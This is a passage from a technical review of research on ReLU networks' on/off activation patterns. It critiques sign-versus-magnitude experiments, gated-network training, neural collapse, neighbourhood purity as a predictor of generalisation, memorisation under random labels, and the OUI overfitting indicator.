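| Fully connected, SVHN | ReLU | Near chance | Loses about 36 points |
| Fully connected, SVHN | GELU | Near chance | Loses about 34 points |
| Fully connected, SVHN | SiLU | Near chance | Loses about 32 points |
| Fully connected, SVHN | Tanh | Near chance | Loses about 2 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Any of the four | Near chance | Keeps 93–95% accuracy |

They conclude that classification depends far more on signs than on magnitudes. Losses in the fully connected networks are still large, which they attribute to asymmetry in the activation functions. Tanh gives outputs of equal size for z and −z, so a sign and a typical magnitude describe its output well. The other functions are asymmetric, ReLU most of all.

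### Whether the comparison is fair

The stored signs depend on the original magnitudes. In the earlier example, with two layers of two neurons, the inputs 0.2 and 0.9 had the same first-layer pattern, but their second-layer patterns were 00 and 11 because the first neuron's output was larger for 0.9. If an experiment randomises the first layer's magnitudes and then restores the stored second-layer pattern, the two inputs remain distinguishable only because of the magnitudes it was supposed to remove.

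Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the two interventions are asymmetric. When they altered magnitudes, they restored the signs in later layers, because the changes would otherwise flip some of those signs and the experiment would no longer isolate magnitudes. They did not restore later signs after flipping some of them, so only the flips could accumulate from layer to layer.

A rough calculation suggests that much of the contrast could come from the repair. Suppose a layer's outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Flipping 20% of the signs gives a vector whose cosine with the original is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and replacing all the magnitudes gives a cosine of 2/π, or about 0.64. The two interventions therefore turn the output vector by similar angles, 53 and 50 degrees. By the angle formula, a following layer with random weights and no biases would change about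 30% of its signs after the first intervention and 28% after the second. The experiment repairs these sign changes only after the second intervention. Trained layers may behave differently from random ones.

When every magnitude is random, the altered earlier layers no longer affect the prediction, because the last hidden layer contains only stored signs and random magnitudes. The experiment then tests only whether the output layer can classify from the last-layer pattern.

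The pattern-only classifier tests the same thing with average magnitudes instead of random ones. It agreed with deep SiLU networks on more than 90% of SVHN images, while such a network lost about 32 points with random magnitudes. If the networks were of similar size, most of that loss must come from noise in the random draws and from giving all neurons the same typical magnitude when some normally have much larger outputs, rather than from missing information about the particular image.

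ReLU networks have a further problem with zeros. The table shows the published formulas applied to a neuron that outputs 2 and one that is off, with 0.7 as the random magnitude.

| State | Original output | Sign flipped | Magnitude replaced | State actually switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | 2 | −2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | Some positive number |

The sign-flipping experiment doesn't show what happens when 20% of a ReLU network's on/off states switch. Flipping the sign of an off neuron's output leaves it at zero, and flipping an on neuron's output makes it negative, which a ReLU can't produce. Flipping an on neuron also changes its output twice as much as turning it off would. SiLU and GELU networks have a similar problem because these functions can't produce large negative outputs. But tanh can, and the tanh networks also fell to chance accuracy, so impossible values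 can't fully explain the drop.

Read literally, the magnitude replacement gives every off neuron a negative output. On average, this shifts the score of class c by −0.8 times the sum of its weights from the off neurons, which contributed nothing in the original network. Göring and colleagues' explanation of the 36-point loss fits this reading, but they don't say whether their code kept off neurons at zero. If it didn't, the experiment overstates how much a ReLU network depends on its activation magnitudes.

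Pooling may help explain why ResNet-18 did so well. Before the output layer, the network averages each channel over all positions of its map, typically 4 × 4 for a CIFAR image. With random magnitudes and correct signs, the average still roughly reflects how many of the 16 positions were on. The output layer receives this graded value for each channel, whereas in a fully connected network it receives only one bit per neuron. Göring and colleagues credit the skip connections, but if the last block's outputs were among the values replaced, as their description implies, skip connections could not affect the result once every magnitude was random.

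A fairer test would change only one layer and let the rest of the network run freely in both cases. In a ReLU layer, the replacement magnitude for each neuron that is on should come from its outputs on other inputs that turn it on, and neurons that are off should stay at zero.

### Swapping signs between images

In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) took 2,488 pairs of images from different classes and combined the activation magnitudes of one image with the activation signs of the other at one point in a network. Yıldırım then let the remaining layers run normally, without restoring later signs. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 predicted the class of the image that supplied the signs in up to 91% of cases.

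In ResNet-50, swapping signs after a ReLU had almost no effect because ReLU outputs are never negative. Yıldırım then swapped signs just before the final ReLU of each residual block, so that the ReLU turned on exactly the neurons that were on for image B, with magnitudes from image A's pre-activations. Up to 88% of predictions followed image B when the swap was made in the last few blocks, but swapping in earlier blocks had little effect. For a ReLU network, this is better evidence than the sign-flipping experiment because the swap gives the layer an on/off pattern that a real image produced.

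Geometry accounts for part of the result. If a and b are the output vectors for the two images, the inner product of the combined vector with b is

Σ |aᵢ| sign(bᵢ) bᵢ = Σ |aᵢ| |bᵢ|,

which has no negative terms. The inner product with a is Σ aᵢ² sign(aᵢ) sign(bᵢ), which is close to zero if the two images' signs agree about half the time. The combined vector therefore points more towards b even if both vectors are random. Yıldırım gives the first identity and relies on the predictions rather than on the similarity between vectors, but a linear output layer also responds to direction. The geometry doesn't explain everything, though, since the same swap had little effect in ResNet-50's earlier blocks.

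Yıldırım also replaced each image's magnitudes with the batch average, which left ViT-B/16 above 90% accuracy but reduced ResNet-50 almost to chance. The ResNet-50 result may not contradict the idea that magnitudes are redundant, because the replacement may also have erased the on/off pattern. It took place after the ReLUs, where Yıldırım treats every sign as positive. If that includes the zeros, every image in a batch received the same values. Using the average only for neurons that were on would remove the differences in magnitude but keep the on/off pattern.

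### Training new weights behind fixed gates

Another way to test on/off states is to keep them and discard the weights. In this line of work, each ReLU's on/off state is called a *gate*, which is either open or closed. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) used two networks of the same design. The first was already trained and stayed fixed, and it determined which gates were open for each image. The second started from random weights and learned to classify the images using the first network's gates in place of its own. For comparison, they took the gates from an untrained network instead.

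| Network and dataset | Optimiser | Random gates | Trained gates | Ordinary ReLU network | Share of the gain recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 95.85% | 97.10% | 97.85% | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% | 85% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% | 51% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% | 86% |
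| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 67.36% | 78.52% | 78.90% | 97% |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% | 95% |

The last column gives the gain from random to trained gates as a share of the gain from random gates to the ordinary network. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a network learns is in its gates. The results for networks with average pooling support this well, but the convolutional network without pooling recovered only half the gain when trained with stochastic gradient descent.

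The gates also developed gradually. In a network with average pooling, gates taken after 10 epochs gave 72% accuracy, and those taken after 60 epochs gave 79.4%.

Besides the gates, the second network receives the image's pixels and learns its weights from the labels, which is enough for 67% accuracy even with random gates. The trained gates also depend on activation sizes, because each layer of the first network computed its gates from the full outputs of the layer before. The results show that once the gates have been computed, the weights that produced them are largely replaceable.

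Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe the contribution of the gates in terms of *active paths*. A path runs from one input number through one neuron in each hidden layer to the output, and it is active if all its neurons are on. Without biases, the network's output is the sum, over all active paths, of the input number times the weights along the path. In a fully connected network, you can count the paths from one input number that are active for both of two images by counting the neurons in each hidden layer that are on for both, then multiplying these counts together.

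Counting the active paths two images share ignores neurons that are off for both, which Hamming distance counts as agreement. It also makes small differences grow with depth. Suppose each image turns on 50 of the 100 neurons in every layer, and that same-class images share 40 of these neurons while different-class images share 30. The normalised Hamming distances are 0.2 and 0.4 at any depth, but same-class images share 1.8 times as many active paths as different-class images with two layers, and 4.2 times as many with five.

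Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that, for a network with fixed gates and random initial weights, the influence of one training image on the prediction for another becomes proportional, in the limit of infinite width, to the number of active paths they share times the inner product of the two images. Class clustering would then help directly, because a correction for one image would carry over mainly to others of its class. The theorem covers the start of training with fixed gates, so it is only a guide to ordinary networks.

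In an earlier study, Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz favoured the opposite view, that ReLU networks work mainly because they learn good weights rather than good gates. They found that fixed random gates did almost as well as ReLUs in networks with one hidden layer, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Lakshminarayanan and Singh got similar results on MNIST, where random gates and an ordinary network differed by only about two points. Learned gates matter much more on CIFAR-10, so the disagreement is largely about which tasks and depths to consider.

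To analyse how ReLU networks learn, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) matches them to gated linear networks, in which the gates are fixed in advance and everything else is linear. To find suitable gates, it records which inputs turn each neuron on at many points during training, clusters neurons with similar records and uses the cluster centres as gates. In its example, four clusters recovered the gates used in its theory. The method assumes that neurons in a cluster keep the same state for each input throughout training, so it would be a poor fit for networks whose patterns keep switching.

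### Neural collapse

On/off patterns might group by class simply because the full outputs do. The full outputs would group this way under *neural collapse*, in which each class's last-layer outputs converge on their average, often after the network already classifies all its training data correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the spread within classes shrank relative to the spread between them as training continued. The class averages, measured from the average of all classes, also approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, and the output weights lined up with them.

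*Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, measures within-class spread by how far outputs lie from their class average, and between-class spread by how far class averages lie from the overall average. Göring and colleagues regard a ratio of within-class to between-class spread below 0.1 as meaningful collapse. In most of their uncollapsed SVHN networks, the ratio was still above 1 after 80 epochs, and the cosine between output weights and class averages was below 0.4, compared with 1 at full collapse. Pattern k-NN still came close to the accuracy of some of these networks.

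Grouping therefore doesn't require collapse. A neuron can be on for every image of a class while its output varies from 0.1 to 10. The k-NN results show that the patterns group by class. Göring and colleagues also cite the high share of images whose pattern occurs only within their own class, but this is weak evidence, because if every image has its own pattern, the share is 100% even when the patterns are random.

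Collapse doesn't guarantee identical patterns either. If a neuron's average output for a class is almost zero, the neuron may be off for half the class's images and output 0.001 for the rest. Its outputs have nearly collapsed, but its on/off state still varies as much as possible within the class.

In some theoretical models, the on/off patterns form before the relative sizes of the activations settle. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer, under the same condition on angles as the 2023 theorem on early alignment and with similarly small initial weights. Early in training, the neurons align with the classes, which puts the outputs of different classes at right angles. The outputs of each class converge on a single direction later, and can still differ in length. Images of a class can therefore share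 an on/off pattern while their activation sizes differ.

*Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) also finds class averages at right angles in an idealised model with a ReLU. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, two averages at right angles can't both be positive at the same neuron, because their inner product would then be positive. Each class would therefore have a separate set of active neurons.

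The usual definition of neural collapse doesn't require classes to activate separate sets of neurons. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, and each outputs 0 for a different one of ten classes and 1 for the other nine. Measured from their overall average, the class averages have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as collapse requires, but any two classes share eight active neurons.

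## Grouping by class and accuracy on new data

A network can classify nearly all its training images correctly and still do badly on new ones. Göring and colleagues tested whether the activation patterns of the training images reveal this. They used neighbourhood purity, which for a training image xᵢ is

πₖ(xᵢ) = (number of the k nearest training images with the same class as xᵢ) / k.

If the five nearest neighbours of an image of a 3 show the digits 3, 3, 5, 3 and 8, the image's purity is 0.6. The image itself is not counted as a neighbour. If it were, it would be its own nearest neighbour, and its purity for k = 5 could never fall below 0.2.

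Across fully connected SiLU networks trained on SVHN, the average purity of the training images for k = 5 had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.834 with test accuracy. This correlation is 1 when two measures put the networks in the same order. The networks had 4 to 1,024 neurons per layer and 1 to 12 hidden layers according to the main text, though the appendix lists depths only up to 10.

Much of this correlation could come from network size. The narrowest networks may be too small to fit even their training images, which would lower both their purity and their test accuracy. Across these sizes, training accuracy might predict test accuracy about as well as purity does. A better comparison would use networks of one size that all fit their training data but differ in test accuracy.

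### A penalty on similar patterns

To change the grouping directly, Göring and colleagues trained networks with an extra term in the loss that penalises images of the same class for turning on the same neurons. On/off states have no slope for training to follow, so the term uses a smooth stand-in for each hidden neuron with pre-activation z:

g = 1/(1 + e^(−z/τ)), with τ = 0.005.

Because τ is so small, g is close to 0 or 1 for most pre-activations. At z = 0.02 it is already 0.98. For each image, the method joins the values from all hidden layers into one vector and scales it to length 1. The penalty is then

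L_rep = average of (gᵢ · gⱼ)² over all pairs of same-class images in a batch,

and the total loss is the ordinary classification loss plus λL_rep. The weight λ is zero for the first five epochs and rises to 500 over the next 200. Training lasts up to 2,500 epochs with no early stopping.

When all values are exactly 0 or 1, gᵢ · gⱼ is the number of neurons that are on for both images, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers that are on for each. If each image turns on 4,000 neurons and they share 3,000, gᵢ · gⱼ is 0.75 and the pair contributes 0.75², or about 0.56, compared with about 0.06 if they share 1,000.

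The main runs used networks with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on SVHN. The SiLU network reached 97% training accuracy but only about 40% test accuracy, compared with about 80% for a normally trained network. Its training purity dropped to 0.34. Further runs with the penalty's weight halved to 250 showed a similar collapse.

In the ReLU network, training accuracy also stayed at 97% or more, while test accuracy and purity fell sharply. The study charts the ReLU result without stating the exact test accuracy, so the 40% figure applies only to SiLU. A GELU network behaved similarly, but a tanh network, for which the penalty used a different stand-in, was partly resistant.

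### Whether this makes grouping necessary

The experiment shows that penalising shared active neurons can make a network's test accuracy collapse while the network still fits its training data. Göring and colleagues make the stronger claim that class grouping is necessary for generalisation, although they acknowledge that the penalty may also affect other properties.

One such property is how many neurons are on. Suppose same-class patterns are already unrelated, with each neuron on for half of all images. Two images then have an inner product of about 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25, and a weight of 500 turns this into 125. By comparison, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a classification loss of 2.3. If each neuron is on for 5% of images instead, unrelated patterns add only 1.25 to the loss. The penalty therefore keeps pushing the network to turn most of its neurons off even after the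 class structure is gone, which could hurt test accuracy by itself.

Applying the same penalty to random pairs of images would help to separate these effects, because it would favour sparse patterns just as strongly without singling out images of the same class. If test accuracy stayed near 80%, the loss of class grouping would be the more likely cause of the collapse. Training length also needs a control, because the study's main sweeps lasted at most 120 epochs.

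The penalty's effect also depends on which kind of similarity it removes. Göring and colleagues tried a version that compared signs, so that neurons that were off for both images counted as agreement, as they do in Hamming distance. In the ReLU, SiLU and GELU networks, this either made training unstable or left enough shared active neurons for some generalisation. They point out that two patterns can differ in half their positions while a quarter of all neurons are active in both. Test accuracy may therefore depend more on shared active neurons than on the Hamming distances that define purity.

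Grouping by class is not strictly necessary for accuracy on new data. In the invented example with ten class bits and 990 random ones, a linear output layer classifies every new input correctly even though the patterns barely group. Real shallow networks show a milder version of this, since they classify test images clearly better than pattern k-NN does. The penalty results make it plausible that wide, deep networks rely on grouping under ordinary training, but they don't rule out other ways to generalise.

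The study also did not test whether grouping is sufficient for accuracy on new data. Testing this would require the opposite intervention, adding a term that pulls same-class patterns together, and checking whether test accuracy rises. Such a term could also group the patterns of training images without grouping those of new images.

### Dropout, training-set size and regularisation

Earlier studies found that patterns and accuracy improve together. In the 2014 dropout experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, k-NN on the patterns improved only when the network's validation error did. They suggest that dropout makes the grouping more robust by adding noise to the choice of active neurons during training. But their experiments provide no evidence that dropout improves the patterns separately from accuracy.

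In 2021, He and colleagues trained 210 MLPs with one hidden layer on MNIST and 480 with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10, varying the number of training images. They measured training time in update steps instead of epochs, because an epoch has more steps when the training set is larger. As the training set grew, simple classifiers identified the classes of test images more accurately from their activation patterns. The reported accuracies, which appear to be for CIFAR-10, rose from 20% to 40% for K-means, from 10% to 45% for k-NN and from 15% to 45% for logistic regression.

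Some of the k-NN gain may come from having more images to search rather than from changes in the network. If k-NN searched only the images used for training, a larger training set gave every test image more candidates for a close neighbour. Using the same reference images for every network would remove this effect. The same concern applies to logistic regression, which also learns from labelled patterns.

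They also trained 345 MLPs on MNIST with and without batch normalisation, gradient clipping (a cap on the size of updates) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). These techniques affected the patterns less than network size, training time or training-set size did. MNIST is a weak test of regularisation, though, because ordinary networks already generalise well on it.

### Networks that memorise

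Training on random labels can help distinguish grouping that reflects a general rule from grouping that results from memorisation. When labels are assigned at random, no rule connects them to the images. A network that fits these labels may still group its training images by assigned label in a late layer, because the output layer has to separate the labels. But a new image has no correct random label, so there is no reason to expect its activation pattern to lie near those of any particular label. Images with nearby patterns may still look similar to it.

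Partly random labels allow a more precise test. Suppose 30% of the images in a ten-class dataset get a random label, which happens to be the right one a tenth of the time, so that 27% of all labels are wrong. If the training patterns group perfectly, purity depends on which label they follow:

| What the patterns follow | Purity by true class | Purity by assigned label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True class | 1 | 0.54 |
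| Assigned label | 0.54 | 1 |

The chance that two images of the same true class have the same assigned label is 0.54. This happens when both labels are correct (0.73²) or both images have the same wrong label (0.27²/9). A network that learns the general rule and stores the exceptions separately should resemble the first row in its earlier layers and move towards the second near the output.

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains that the random labels must sometimes be right. If the procedure always replaced the true label with a wrong one, the label "cat" would mean the image isn't a cat, and the network could learn something general from that.

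When He and colleagues randomised 10%, 20% or 30% of the MNIST labels, nearly every image still had its own pattern, except in narrow networks. The patterns still grouped by class, but less well. This fits the idea that noise weakens the general rule without destroying it. However, they didn't report whether the mislabelled images lay near their true class or their assigned one, which is where the predictions in the two rows of the table differ.

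They also tried to train networks on images of random pixels, but the networks didn't learn. An MLP with 100 hidden neurons had only 11.24% training accuracy after 500 epochs. They take this as evidence that structure in the images drives the organisation of the patterns. But because these networks failed to learn their training labels, the result can't show how a memorising network arranges its patterns.

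*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks trained on real images with random labels reach zero training error on several datasets but don't generalise to the true test labels. *Memorization in image classification* (October 2026) found that networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on unseen ones. Both findings fit the prediction that any grouping the random labels produce doesn't carry over to new images, but they concern the networks' outputs, not their activation patterns.

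The closest measurement inside a network comes from *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018), which trained 60 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. It approximated each layer's outputs for batches of 50 images of one class as combinations of a few non-negative components. If a few components suffice, the images activate the layer in similar ways. Networks with more random labels needed more components in the later layers, up to the second-to-last convolutional layer. Images of the same class clustered only in the last convolutional layer, just before the classification layer.

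This suggests that memorising networks group examples of a class in late layers, so grouping in the middle layers may be better evidence that a network has learned a general rule than grouping in the last layer. However, the method used activation values rather than on/off states, and it measured variation within each class without comparing classes.

Counting activation patterns would not reveal the difference. Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of patterns stayed near the level expected at initialisation even on memorisation tasks, which should have increased it.

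### Pattern divergence as a sign of overfitting

A related line of work tries to detect overfitting from patterns without using any labels. Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *OUI Need to Talk About Weight Decay*, define the Overfitting-Underfitting Indicator (OUI) of a layer as

OUI = 2 × average of min(d, 0.5) over all pairs of different training images,

where d is the normalised Hamming distance between the two layer patterns. The network's OUI is the average over its hidden layers. They associate values near 0 with underfitting, because all images then have nearly the same pattern, and values near 1 with overfitting, because the patterns then look random. In practice they estimated it from 28 random pairs per batch, once every ten batches.

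They used OUI to choose the strength of weight decay, training each of three networks with a range of values.

| Network and dataset | OUI with weak decay | OUI at the best setting | Best validation accuracy | OUI with strong decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-BC-100, CIFAR-100 | About 0.9 | About 0.7 | 79.5% | Below 0.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, TinyImageNet | About 0.8 | About 0.65 | 62.26% | Below 0.6 |
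| ResNet-34, ImageNet | About 0.7 | About 0.65 | 73.75% | Below 0.6 |

They recommend keeping OUI between 0.6 and 0.8. At the best settings for DenseNet and ResNet-34, OUI settled within the first 15% of training, long before the loss did, so it could allow bad runs to be stopped early. The range identifies excessive weight decay fairly well but hardly detects overfitting except in DenseNet. The weakly regularised ResNet-34, which they describe as mildly overfitting, was inside the recommended range. They also derived the range from the same experiments they used to support it.

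OUI contains almost no information about class clustering. Apart from the cut at 0.5, the average distance is the average of 2p(1 − p) over the neurons, where p is the share of images that turn a neuron on. Shuffling each neuron's states among the images would therefore destroy all grouping by class but leave this average unchanged.

OUI can be high even when patterns group perfectly by class. Suppose every image in a class has the same pattern and the patterns of any two classes differ in half their positions. With ten equally common classes, nine tenths of pairs have a distance of 0.5 and the rest have a distance of 0, so OUI is 0.9. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it is 0.99. Unrelated patterns also give an OUI of about 0.9 if each neuron is on for 34% of images, and 0.64 if each is on for 20%. The drop in OUI under stronger weight decay may thus occur only because more neurons are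 almost always on or almost always off.

A later version of the indicator makes this dependence explicit. For each neuron, it counts the images in a batch that turn the neuron on and those that don't, then divides the smaller count by half the batch size. A neuron that is on for 16 of 64 images scores 0.5. The layer's OUI is the average of its neurons' scores, computed without comparing images to each other.

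In *OUI as a Structural Observable*, Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2026) use this version and caution that no OUI range is good for every network. In a reinforcement-learning method that trains one network to choose actions and another to predict rewards, the best action networks tended to have a higher OUI than the best reward predictors. *OUIDecay* (2026) uses OUI to adjust each layer's weight decay during training. Both papers use OUI as a training signal, and neither requires the patterns to group by class.

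### Training images, test images and what purity adds

Göring and colleagues correlated test accuracy with the purity of training images among other training images. Even when an image is excluded from its own neighbours, the network has already trained on its label. A memorising network could therefore have high training purity in its last layer and still do no better than chance on test images. None of these studies measured training purity in networks trained on fully random labels, so it is unknown whether purity would wrongly suggest good test accuracy in that case.

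Purity for test images is calculated differently, using each image's neighbours in the training set. With one neighbour, average test purity equals the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification. With more neighbours, it also depends on the size of the majority. In wide, deep networks, pattern k-NN has nearly the same accuracy as the network, so test purity would usually add little to test accuracy as a score.

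Training purity is more useful when there are no labelled test images. In the penalised SiLU network, a training purity of 0.34 indicated poor accuracy on new data, which the training accuracy of 97% did not. With enough labelled test images, it is better to measure accuracy on them directly. A rank correlation of 0.834 across networks of very different sizes is too weak to show which of two similar networks will be more accurate on new data.

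Unlike overall accuracy, purity also has a separate value for each image. For example, two networks could have the same test accuracy, but one could group all the 4s together while the other scatters some among the 9s. Low purity would identify the 4s whose patterns resemble those of 9s, even if the output layer still classified them correctly.
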